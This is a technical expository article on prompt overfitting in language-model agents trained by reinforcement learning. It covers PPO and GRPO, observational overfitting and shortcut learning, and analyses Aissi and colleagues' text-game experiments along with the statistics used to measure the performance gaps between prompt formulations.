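# Prompt overfitting in language model agents trained by reinforcement learning

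## The setting and the definition of prompt overfitting

Prompt overfitting is a weakness of language model agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent might play a game, work through a website or call software tools, and training makes the choices that earned reward more probable. If every training episode describes the agent's situation in one fixed wording, the agent often does well with that wording and clearly worse when the same situation is described in other words or another layout. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, by analogy with observational overfitting, an older term for when trained agents rely on irrelevant features of what they observe.

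### A language model as an agent

A language model reads text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To act as an agent, the model interacts in a loop with an environment, which is the program that runs the game or the website. At each step, the environment supplies a goal and an observation in words, but the agent never sees the environment's full state. A template called a prompt formulation arranges the goal, the observation and usually a list of available actions into the text that the model reads. The model's probabilities determine which action the agent takes, and the environment carries out the action and returns a reward and a new observation. An episode is one run of this loop from start to finish, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal.

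One of the games Aissi and colleagues use is TextWorld Commonsense, a house-tidying game from *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020). The program scatters objects at random, and the agent has to put each one where people would normally keep it. For example, an apple goes in the refrigerator. The medium difficulty level has two or three objects and a single room.

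In one opening state, the agent's goal is to clean the kitchen. The fridge and the oven are empty, an open cupboard holds a bottle of cold water, a clean mug stands on the dining table, and the agent carries nothing. It can close the fridge, the cupboard or the oven, or take the bottle or the mug. Aissi and colleagues turn this state into a prompt in four ways. $P_0$ has four labelled blocks on separate lines (actions, goal, observation, inventory), followed by a request for the next action on the final line. $P_1$ shuffles the order of the blocks, and $P_2$ wraps each block in XML-like opening and closing tags. $P_3$ is continuous prose. It opens with a short welcome and an explanation that the house is a mess and that things out of place belong back in their proper location. It then gives the same actions, goal and room description, and breaks off mid-sentence where the action should follow.

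### The decision process and the policy

Formally, the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process with goals:

$$M = (S, A, T, R, G, O, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions (each a string of tokens), $G$ the set of goals, and $O$ the set of observations, which are texts describing states. $T$ determines the next state from the current state and action. $R$ gives the numerical reward for an action in a state under a goal, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For an episode $\tau$ with goal $g$, the return $R_g(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of its rewards, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

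On top of this, Aissi and colleagues place a set of formulations $P = \{P_1, \dots, P_n\}$. Each $P_i$ takes an observation and a goal and returns a prompt. They assume that every formulation preserves information, in the following sense: if $\pi_i^*$ is an optimal policy that reads prompts in formulation $P_i$, and $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy that reads the raw observations and goals, then for every goal

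$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_i^*}[R_g(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi^*}[R_g(\tau)].$$

So no template omits anything that an ideal player would need. The welcome text in $P_3$, which $P_0$ lacks, is consistent with this assumption because it is identical in every episode. It therefore gives no information about the particular state, and an ideal player could do without it. A real language model, however, may well benefit from being told that misplaced things belong back in their places. In that case, a difference in performance between $P_0$ and $P_3$ would reflect this hint as well as the change in layout.

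The policy itself comes straight from the model's token probabilities. The probability of an action $a$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_{|a|}$, given a prompt $p$, is a product:

$$\mathbb{P}(a \mid p) = \prod_{k=1}^{|a|} \mathbb{P}(w_k \mid p, w_{<k})$$

Every factor is below one, so long actions come out improbable merely because they are long. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, ran into this in a cooking game, where picking up the tomato was the right move but took more tokens than serving the dish. Aissi and colleagues adopt a remedy from that work and take the geometric mean, then rescale so that the probabilities of all available actions add up to one:

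$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(a \mid p)^{1/|a|}}{\sum_{a' \in A} \mathbb{P}(a' \mid p)^{1/|a'|}}$$

Suppose a three-token action has probability 0.5 at each token and a five-token action has 0.6. The raw products are 0.125 and 0.078, which favours the short one. After normalisation the scores are 0.5 and 0.6, and the order flips. (Tan and colleagues themselves prefer to divide by the number of words, because the second half of a split word is nearly certain once the first half is there.)

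Because the agent can only choose from the list, it never produces an invalid action. If it succeeds less often under a new formulation, it must be making worse choices among valid actions. Agents that write their actions as free text can also fail because the environment cannot parse what they wrote.

### PPO, GRPO and supervised fine-tuning

Aissi and colleagues train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robot control and Atari games. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy. For each action the algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, the amount by which the outcome beat expectation, and the expectation comes from a value function that the algorithm learns alongside the policy. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and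 lowers the others by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action earns no further credit once its probability has grown by 20 per cent, which keeps a single batch of episodes from dragging the policy too far.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value function, which according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) typically needs a network as large as the policy itself. The model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward measured against the group:

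$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a workaround that delays updates until enough samples with a nonzero advantage have accumulated. In a game of many steps, GRPO gives every token of an episode the same advantage, whereas PPO can estimate a separate advantage for each token. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on small agents in *RAGEN*. PPO was more stable in a betting task and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, while GRPO was more stable on a slippery grid where chance makes the value of a position hard to estimate.

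Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no reward. It trains the model on recorded answers or action sequences from a human, a program or another model, raising the probability that the model gives to each recorded token. The model therefore learns only from the situations in the recordings, while under PPO and GRPO it learns from whatever its own actions lead to.

### What counts as prompt overfitting

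Aissi and colleagues say that a policy $\pi$ trained with formulation $P_i$ shows prompt overfitting if its expected reward under $P_i$ is significantly higher than under some formulation $P_j$ in the set $P$.

The definition sets no threshold for "significantly". Aissi and colleagues apply a chi-squared test to the success rates and treat formulations as equivalent when the p-value exceeds 0.05. The test assesses whether a gap is likely to be due to chance, and its result depends on the number of episodes. If a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes under one formulation and 85 per cent under another, it passes as consistent after 100 episodes of each (p is about 0.29), but the same policy fails after 1,000 of each (p is below 0.001). Comparing agents therefore requires the size of the gap as well as the test result. Success rates also miss part of the loss, since an agent that wanders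 before reaching the goal earns less discounted reward but still counts as successful.

The larger gap in the definition concerns which formulations belong in $P$. A policy counts as overfitted if it fails on just one of them, so a longer list makes that result more likely, and preserving information is a weak condition for inclusion. A prompt in a reversible cipher or another language still contains everything an ideal player needs. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) translated a whole navigation game into French. Their agent, trained in English, reached its goal in 2 per cent of episodes, against 30 per cent for random moves. Taken literally, the definition counts this as prompt overfitting, but it also counts nearly every agent as overfitted. The term is informative only for formulations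 that a competent reader of the training prompt would handle easily, such as reordered blocks, different delimiters or a plain paraphrase. Which formulations qualify is a judgement that has to be argued for each set of prompts.

The definition also ignores how the model performed before training, so a gap that meets it can't be attributed to training unless the gap was also measured beforehand. Suppose a model succeeds 40 per cent of the time under $P_0$ and 20 per cent under $P_3$, and after training on $P_0$ reaches 90 and 70. It meets the definition, even though it improved by 50 points under both prompts and the 20-point gap was there before training. A gap that predates training reflects prompt sensitivity, the tendency of language models to change their behaviour when someone rewords a prompt, whether or not the models have been trained on the task. On the easy games of TextWorld Commonsense,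 the smallest model tested by Aissi and colleagues ranged from 73 to 83 per cent across the four formulations before any training. Tan and colleagues found that leaving out an article, as in "pick up tomato" for "pick up the tomato", gave the last word an extremely low probability.

Prompt overfitting also differs from failure on new tasks. Murugesan and colleagues built their training games from two thirds of the objects and kept the remaining third for a second test set. An agent that fails on that set may not know where an unfamiliar object belongs, and rewording the prompt would not help it. In prompt overfitting, the state, the goal and the right action stay the same when the prompt changes. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents a third kind of fragility, in which the text stays fixed and the model itself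 is altered. Pruning 20 per cent of the channels in the model's feed-forward layers nearly eliminated an agent's performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

### From GLAM to agents trained in their target environments

Training such agents on one prompt goes back to GLAM, the method of Carta and colleagues. They used PPO to train Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, in BabyAI-Text, a grid world described in sentences. The agent has six commands and must find, fetch or unlock things among eight irrelevant objects. Its success rate passed 80 per cent after 250,000 steps, while a version without pretraining was still under 20 per cent after 1.5 million.

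Carta and colleagues used a single prompt template, which they called "arbitrary and simple". It listed the possible actions, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions. They did not tune it because they expected the model to adapt to whatever template it trained on, and it did. But when they replaced the action names with synonyms, performance fell by 87 per cent, which they attributed to overfitting of the action vocabulary. Five of the six people who developed GLAM also worked on the study of prompt overfitting that Aissi and colleagues published in the *Findings* of the NAACL conference in April 2025. That study tests the assumption behind GLAM's untuned template and reports drops in success of more than 30 per cent under some other formulations.

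In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) later trained a 32-billion-parameter model, about forty times the size of GLAM's, directly in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine consumer apps with 457 functions that the agent calls by writing Python code. With only 24 training scenarios, it beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points. In an environment like this, the wording that matters includes the interface, meaning the names, descriptions and formats the agent uses to call its tools. The harder of AppWorld's two test sets includes apps not used in training, so both the task and the interface change, and a low score cannot be attributed to either one alone.

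## Why the reward allows a policy to depend on one prompt

The reward pushes a model to adapt to its training prompt, as GLAM's developers expected, but it depends only on what the agent does under that prompt, so a policy that would fail with other prompts can earn the same reward as one that would cope with them.

### What the gradient contains

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the expected return of a model with weights $\theta$ when every episode uses formulation $P_i$. Policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO and GRPO belong, move the weights in the direction

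$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid P_i(o_t, g)\big)\Big],$$

where $o_t$, $a_t$ and $\hat{A}_t$ are the observation, action and advantage at step $t$. Every action probability in this formula is a probability given a prompt that $P_i$ produced. Clipping makes no difference, because the new and old probabilities in PPO's ratio refer to the same prompt. Aissi and colleagues write their PPO loss as a function of the set of formulations that the training episodes draw on. When that set contains only $P_0$, the loss has no term for $P_1$, $P_2$ or $P_3$.

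If two policies assign the same action probabilities to every prompt $P_i$ can produce, they generate the same episodes equally often under $P_i$ and so have the same expected return, even if one acts perfectly under $P_j$ and the other always picks the worst action. Supervised fine-tuning on one formulation also has no $P_j$ term in its loss, so only experiments that change the training method while holding the prompt fixed can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

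How training under $P_i$ affects behaviour under $P_j$ depends on how the policy stores what it learns. If the policy is a lookup table with a separate entry for each combination of prompt and action, an update under $P_i$ changes only the entries for $P_i$ prompts. The agent behaves under $P_j$ exactly as it did before training, so the performance gap that opens between the two is entirely due to its improvement under $P_i$.

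A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose one small update, with learning rate $\eta$, reinforces action $a$ after prompt $p_i$, and $p_j$ describes the same situation in formulation $P_j$. To first order, the log-probability of $a$ after $p_j$ changes by

$$\eta \hat{A}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid p_j) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid p_i).$$

The dot is an inner product, the sum of the products of the two gradients' corresponding components. If it is positive, a successful action becomes more probable under $P_j$ too. If it is zero, the network behaves like the lookup table. If it is negative, improving the policy under $P_i$ makes the policy worse under $P_j$. The formula covers a single small step, and the gradients change during training, so it does not predict how a whole run will end.

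An update under one formulation can raise or lower the log-odds of the right action under another. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions, and the log-odds of the right one are a weighted sum of prompt features. One feature represents the content, which both formulations share, and each layout has its own marker, so the prompts are $(1,1,0)$ under $P_i$ and $(1,0,1)$ under $P_j$. Their inner product is 1, and that of the first with itself is 2, so a gradient update under $P_i$ that raises the log-odds there by 0.2 raises them by 0.1 under $P_j$. If the markers are replaced with one feature for the position of the right action in the list, the prompts might be $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$. The inner products are then −1 and 5, so the same gain under $P_i$ lowers the log-odds under $P_j$ by 0.04.

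A gap after training can thus mean incomplete transfer, and showing that training did damage requires the untrained model's score under $P_j$. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, report scores before and after training for tool calling. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and tested it on 2,501 requests, with the original tool descriptions and with altered ones. Accuracy rose from 63.7 to 73.3 per cent on the original interface and from an average of 33.9 to 40.6 per cent on the altered ones. The gap grew by about three points even though the model improved on both the original and altered interfaces. With Qwen3.5-4B, whose developers had already trained it to use tools, accuracy also rose on both, but the gap shrank from 10.2 to 8.4 points.

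Each result comes from a single training run, with a confidence interval of up to two points either way, so the changes in the gap are less certain than the first model's gains. Many of the alterations also add a cheaper or faster tool that becomes the right choice. Part of the gap therefore reflects a failure to consider a tool's stated cost or speed, rather than prompt overfitting alone.

### Three policies that earn the same reward

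Suppose an agent is in a corridor with a goal to its left or right. The prompt states which side the goal is on and declares two command words, for example that "pim" means go left and "tov" means go right. The agent earns 1 for moving towards the goal and 0 otherwise. Policy A reads the declaration and uses the word it assigns to the goal's direction. Policy B has memorised that "pim" goes left and "tov" goes right, and ignores the declaration. Policy C has memorised two declarations, this one and the one with the meanings swapped, and recognises which one is in the prompt.

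If every training episode uses the first declaration, A, B and C all earn 1. If a share $e$ of the episodes instead uses the reversed declaration, B walks the wrong way in those episodes and its expected reward falls to $1-e$, while A and C still earn 1. Adding a third declaration with two new words also lowers C's expected reward, because C has nothing stored for those words and can only guess between them.

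| Policy | First declaration only | Share $e$ of episodes reversed | Two new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reads the declaration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, memorised one | 1 | $1-e$ | 1/2 |
| C, memorised two | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Adding declarations to training does not remove the problem in principle, because for any finite list some version of C has memorised all of it. Tajdini and colleagues make this point about training on many tool interfaces, where the objective requires success under each interface but does not require the policy to treat equivalent interfaces alike. A longer list does make memorising harder, since C needs a new entry for every declaration while A's rule stays the same size. That pressure comes from the limits of the network rather than from the reward, which is still 1 for a C that has memorised the whole list.

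A difference in reward must also affect the update. Under GRPO, it has no effect if B never uses the other word under the reversed declaration, because all its attempts then fail and get the same reward. If B picks the right word 1 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain a success to learn from. Under the first declaration, all of B's attempts succeed, so the reward does not move B towards A there either.

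*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) formally analyzes agents trained on only some of the possible environments. Such an agent cannot be sure which environment it faces at test time, so the problem is partially observable even if each environment is fully observable on its own. A policy that is optimal in training can then do arbitrarily badly at test time. In the corridor, this difficulty would arise if the prompt left out the declaration. An agent with several tries should then say "pim" and switch to "tov" if it moves the wrong way, but training on a single declaration gives no extra reward for being ready to switch.

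The same paper notes that the difficulty disappears when one policy is optimal in every candidate environment. Policy A is such a policy as long as the declaration is in the prompt. One also exists for formulations that preserve information, provided that no two of them produce the same text for situations that call for different actions. Training may still settle on a policy that is optimal only for the formulation it used, so prompt overfitting in this setting does not result from missing information.

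### Observational overfitting

The idea predates language model agents. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studied agents that play the video game Sonic the Hedgehog from the screen image. The agents trained on 47 levels and were tested on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the agent's choice, highlighted the scoreboard and timer. Both change as the agent advances. An agent given only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

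To model this, Song and colleagues keep the rules of the game fixed and vary only what the agent observes. In level $\ell$, the observation of state $s$ is

$$\phi_\ell(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\ell(s)\big).$$

The function $f$ extracts features that have the same meaning in every level, such as the positions of the character and the monsters. The function $g_\ell$ adds features whose form depends on the level, such as textures and background, and $h$ combines the two into one observation. A policy generalises if it relies on the features from $f$ and ignores those from $g_\ell$.

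For a prompt, $f$ corresponds to the goal, the situation and the available actions, and $g_\ell$ to the layout and wording that a formulation gives them. The analogy is inexact because a template's fixed text, unlike a scoreboard, does not change with progress. A policy can still come to depend on how the template presents the parts that vary. For instance, it may rely on the goal always following the same label or an action always having the same name.

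The linear model that Song and colleagues analyse fits this case well because its $g_\ell$ also contains the state, in an encoding specific to the level. In the model's smallest version, the state is a number $s$ and the ideal action is $-s$. The observation contains $s$ and a second copy multiplied by the level's sign $\ell$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The policy's action is $k_1 s + k_2 \ell s$. In a level with $\ell = +1$, every pair of weights with $k_1 + k_2 = -1$ produces the ideal action, but only $k_1 = -1$, $k_2 = 0$ also does so when $\ell = -1$.

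Gradient descent on the first level changes both weights by the same amount at every step. If both start at zero, training stops at $k_1 = k_2 = -\tfrac12$. In the other level their contributions cancel, so the action is zero, as it was before training. In this example, the prompts in the earlier formula would be $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, whose inner product is zero. If the policy is trained on both levels, the only solution is the one that ignores the second copy.

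Song and colleagues prove the general result for many dimensions and random levels. Gradient descent cannot remove starting weights in directions that the training levels never exercise, and each additional level exercises more of these directions. With a ten-dimensional state, 1,000 irrelevant dimensions and random starting weights of unit variance, their formulas give an expected loss on new levels of 105 before training, about 76 after one training level, 50 after ten and 1 after a hundred. If the weights start at zero, one level reduces the expected loss from 5 to about 1.3. The large effect of starting weights in this model is relevant to language models because they start from pretrained weights.

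### Shortcut learning and the choice among equal policies

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem across machine learning. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures correctly by shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). It learns location, and drops to random guessing when the shapes are moved.

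Testing on new pictures did not reveal this rule, because the stars and moons were still in their usual corners. Testing an agent on new games with the training prompt has the same limitation, and B would pass. Tajdini and colleagues treat dependence on a tool interface as shortcut learning because a policy that reads the tool descriptions makes the same calls in training as one that relies on a familiar name or a place in the list.

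Because such policies earn the same reward, the reward alone does not determine which of them training reaches. According to Geirhos and colleagues, that depends on the network's architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. Their own example depends on the architecture, since a convolutional network processes every part of an image in the same way and so could not have used location. They also cite evidence that gradient descent favours simple functions.

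Song and colleagues found a similar spread in CoinRun, a platform game. Networks that all scored 10 on 100 training levels scored from 3 to 6.5 on new ones. CoinRun's levels differ in more than appearance, so observational overfitting explains only part of that spread, but the result shows that training scores can be a poor guide to performance on new levels.

### The pull of the pretrained model

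Developers usually train a language model to follow written instructions before anyone uses it as an agent, so it may already behave much like policy A. Memorising two words is the easy option for a blank network, but a language model doesn't start as one. The corridor game shows roughly how much this helps. Let the log-odds of the correct word be $u + v$, where $u$ measures how strongly the model follows the declaration and $v$ measures how strongly it associates each word with its direction in the first declaration. Suppose that before reinforcement learning the model has no such association and follows the declaration 80 per cent of the time, so $v = 0$ and $u \approx 1.39$.

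If $u$ and $v$ respond equally to the gradient, training on the first declaration raises them equally. After each has risen by 2, the model picks the correct word 99.5 per cent of the time. With two new words, only $u$ counts, and the model succeeds 97 per cent of the time, up from 80 per cent before training. Under the reversed declaration, the association favours the wrong word, so the log-odds are $u - v$ and success stays at 80 per cent. The same training run therefore appears to transfer almost fully or not at all, depending on the test prompt. A real model could divide the change between $u$ and $v$ quite differently, and the reward does not determine the split.

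Many training recipes also subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, usually $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For prompt $p$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid p)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. If the trainer computes this only on training prompts, it cannot separate A from B any better than the reward can. In the corridor, both always choose a word to which the untrained model gave probability 0.8, so both incur a divergence of $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$.

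The penalty can still help indirectly. Limiting how much the model changes under the training prompt tends to keep the shared weights, and therefore the behaviour under other prompts, closer to the pretrained model. This helps protect that behaviour from damage, but it can also hold back improvements that would have carried over. Tajdini and colleagues' figures come from GRPO runs without this penalty. To favour A over B directly, the loss needs a term that involves other prompts, such as a consistency penalty, which compares the model's behaviour across equivalent prompts.

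## Training on one prompt and testing on others in text games

The reward does not determine how a policy behaves under other prompts, so only an experiment can measure how much performance it loses under them. Aissi and colleagues trained models with PPO on one prompt formulation and then tested them on all four. They also tested the smaller models before training.

### The games, the prompts and the models

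TWC-Medium, the medium level of TextWorld Commonsense, draws mostly on everyday knowledge of where things belong, while BabyAI-Text, the grid world from GLAM, depends more on exploration. Aissi and colleagues chose the medium level because the easy one left little to learn, as the untrained Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters already solved 83 to 90 per cent of the easy games, depending on the prompt formulation. In BabyAI-Text, observations consist of stock sentences such as "You see a purple box 2 steps left", and the agent chooses among the same six commands at every step: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle.

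The formulations $P_0$ to $P_3$ are similar in both games but differ in detail. In TWC-Medium, $P_1$ moves the list of actions from the top of the prompt to the bottom, just before the request for the next action, and the published example also puts quotation marks around the actions. In BabyAI-Text, $P_1$ only swaps the goal and the action list. $P_2$ (tags) and $P_3$ (prose) keep the order of $P_0$ in both games. The BabyAI-Text version of $P_3$ first says that the agent is in a maze and has a task to solve. This is a much weaker hint than the one about misplaced things in the TWC-Medium version.

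Aissi and colleagues used five models. Three were versions of Flan-T5, with 78 million, 780 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, which processes the whole prompt in both directions before producing an answer, and Google had already trained it to follow instructions. The other two, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) and the first Llama (7 billion), are decoder-only models, which process text from left to right, and neither had instruction training. The Flan-T5 models did better than the decoder-only models, even when they were smaller, but the instruction training may explain this just as well as the architecture.

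Training ran for 500,000 steps in each setting, with five random seeds. The whole study took 17,200 GPU hours. Because of the compute required, the two largest models trained only on $P_0$ and only in the household game.

### Success under the training prompt and under the others

In TWC-Medium, the two smaller Flan-T5 models succeeded in at most 45 per cent of episodes before training, and GPT-Neo in at most 20 per cent. After training on $P_0$, both Flan-T5 models exceeded 90 per cent under $P_0$, and GPT-Neo was close to 85 per cent.

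Success then fell by over 30 per cent when the test prompt changed from $P_0$ to $P_3$ in TWC-Medium, and by a similar amount from $P_0$ to $P_2$ in BabyAI-Text. Aissi and colleagues do not say whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original rate, but the difference is small here. Starting from 90 per cent, a fall of 30 percentage points leaves 60 per cent, and a fall of 30 per cent of the original rate leaves 63. The BabyAI-Text result is more surprising, because $P_2$ keeps the order of $P_0$ and changes little except the delimiters.

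Aissi and colleagues give the success rates of the two largest models under each prompt formulation after training on $P_0$. The last two columns are derived from these rates.

| Model | $P_0$ | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ | Mean | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

The two models have almost the same gap, but it comes from different prompt changes. Llama's score drops most when the blocks change order, which lowers Flan-T5's score by only four points. Flan-T5's score drops most when the prompt is written as prose. A left-to-right model like Llama might well be more sensitive to order, but one model of each kind is too few to establish that. There are no untrained scores for either model in TWC-Medium, so some of the gap may have existed before training.

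Aissi and colleagues also trained the two smaller Flan-T5 models on $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$, and found prompt overfitting each time. How poorly an agent does on a formulation therefore depends on which one it trained on. If $P_3$ were simply harder than $P_0$, agents would score low on it whichever formulation they trained on. The formulations do differ, though, in how easily a model learns from them. The 78-million-parameter model made little progress in BabyAI-Text when it trained on $P_0$ but did very well there when it trained on $P_3$.

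### How much of the skill carried over

Despite these drops, training on $P_0$ alone raised the average success rate over all four formulations in both games and for both of the smaller Flan-T5 models. The p-values come from a test of whether the four success rates are equal.

| Game and model | Mean, untrained | Mean, trained on $P_0$ | p, untrained | p, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWC-Medium, 78M | 0.28 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.12 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
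| TWC-Medium, 780M | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.045 |
| BabyAI-Text, 78M | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.38 ± 0.23 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| BabyAI-Text, 780M | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.0015 |

These means include $P_0$, so they overstate how well the agents do with unfamiliar prompts. In TWC-Medium, the 78-million-parameter model scored between 0.90 and 1 under $P_0$ and averaged 0.80 overall, so it must have averaged between 0.73 and 0.77 under the other three formulations. Before training, its average on those three was at most 0.37, which assumes it failed every episode under $P_0$. Training on $P_0$ alone therefore at least roughly doubled its success on the other three.

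By the same calculation, the 780-million-parameter model scores 0.77 to 0.81 on the three unfamiliar formulations, up from about 0.38. This gain is between 60 and 80 per cent of its gain under $P_0$, so most of the skill transferred. The lookup table of the previous section is a poor model of this agent because it would have gained nothing outside $P_0$.

The evidence for transfer is weaker in BabyAI-Text. Even if the 780-million-parameter model scored perfectly under $P_0$, its average on the other three formulations would be about 0.51, some ten points above its untrained level. The figures for the 78-million-parameter model are compatible with no transfer. Some of what transferred may be knowledge of the commands. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) points out that GLAM's developers wrote the BabyAI-Text prompt for agents that learn from the reward what each action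 does. The prompts of Aissi and colleagues also list the six commands without explanation, so an untrained model has to guess what "toggle" does. What it learns about the commands in training then helps under all four formulations, because the command names stay the same.

The table also gives some evidence on whether training caused the gaps. Aissi and colleagues don't define the ± figures, but they probably describe the spread across formulations. If so, the clearest case is the 780-million model, which did about equally well under every formulation before training and very unequally afterwards. Its best and worst formulations in BabyAI-Text must differ by at least 40 points, because four numbers with a standard deviation of 0.24 can't be closer together than that. The 78-million model's spread in TWC-Medium was 0.13 before training and 0.12 after, so training raised its scores overall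 without making them more unequal, though the model still meets the definition of prompt overfitting.

Even the 780-million-parameter model's consistency across prompts before training may partly reflect guessing, since an agent that mostly guesses will score about the same under any wording. The model succeeded in 41 per cent of episodes before training, not far above the 30 per cent that random moves achieved in a similar navigation game in the GLAM experiments. On the easy household games, where it succeeded far more often, its scores under the four prompt formulations differed by seven points.

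### What the measures hide

Developers usually see the success rate on the training prompt, which is 0.90 for Llama and does not measure performance on other prompts. Llama's mean across prompts, 0.79, includes the others but does not show how much success varies between them. An agent that scored 0.79 on every prompt would have the same mean and no prompt overfitting. The mean also depends on how often each prompt is used in testing. If half of the test episodes had used $P_0$, Llama's mean would have been 0.83.

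The worst-case gap, 0.18 for Llama, is the measure closest to the definition. It has the opposite fault of exaggerating when there are few episodes, because it compares the highest and lowest of several noisy scores. If an agent's true success rate is 80 per cent under each of four formulations, its best and worst scores will differ by about 12 points on average through chance alone with 50 episodes per formulation, and by about 4 points with 500.

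The chi-squared test is meant to deal with this noise. With $n$ episodes per formulation, success rates $s_1, \dots, s_4$ and mean $\bar{s}$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{n \sum_{i=1}^{4} (s_i - \bar{s})^2}{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}.$$

If the true rates are equal, the test statistic exceeds 7.8 only 5 per cent of the time. Aissi and colleagues take a p-value above 0.05 as a sign of homogeneous scores, but it means only that the data are compatible with equal rates, and small samples can also be compatible with very unequal ones. After 50 episodes of each formulation, Llama's four scores would give a statistic of 5.6 (p = 0.13) and would pass as homogeneous despite the 18-point gap. After 100 of each, the statistic would be 11.2 (p = 0.01). Aissi and colleagues don't report the number of test episodes, so it is hard to judge how strong their evidence for homogeneity is.

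To claim that two formulations are equivalent, one must first say how large a difference is negligible, then collect enough episodes to rule out anything larger. For two success rates near 90 per cent and a margin of five points, that takes about 200 episodes of each, even if the observed rates are identical. Episodes pooled from five training runs are not all independent, because those from the same run share the same weights. The number of runs therefore limits what one can conclude about the training method.

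All of these measures compare totals, which can be equal even when the agent succeeds in different games. If an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of games under $P_0$ and 80 per cent under $P_1$, it may fail the same fifth of games under both, or it may fail two separate fifths, in which case the outcome depends on the wording in 40 per cent of games. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured this effect on language tasks, using models trained on recorded answers without reinforcement learning. On average, 54 per cent of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, and a single template was rarely the best or the worst throughout. No comparable measurement exists for the text games, although it would only require playing the same starting states under each prompt and comparing the results pair by pair.

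Aissi and colleagues give an example of the detours that success rates miss, showing how the 780-million-parameter model, trained on $P_0$, plays one game under each formulation. It needs the fewest actions under $P_0$. Under $P_2$ it repeats a loop of two actions four times before taking the right ones. The published prompts describe only the current state, so an agent that has just undone its last move gets the same prompt as before and is likely to make the same move again. It presumably escapes because it samples its actions and eventually picks a less probable one. With a discount factor of 0.99, eight wasted actions would reduce the final reward by about 8 per cent. This is only one game, and a comparison of average episode lengths would have been more informative.

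### How far the results reach

The models date from 2021 to early 2023 and are small by current standards. Size may help, since the largest drops at 2.7 and 7 billion parameters are about 20 per cent of the $P_0$ score, compared with over 30 per cent among the smaller models in the same game. The results also come from only two games, and the amount of transfer differs between them. The four formulations were written by hand and cover a tiny part of the possible ways to lay out a prompt.

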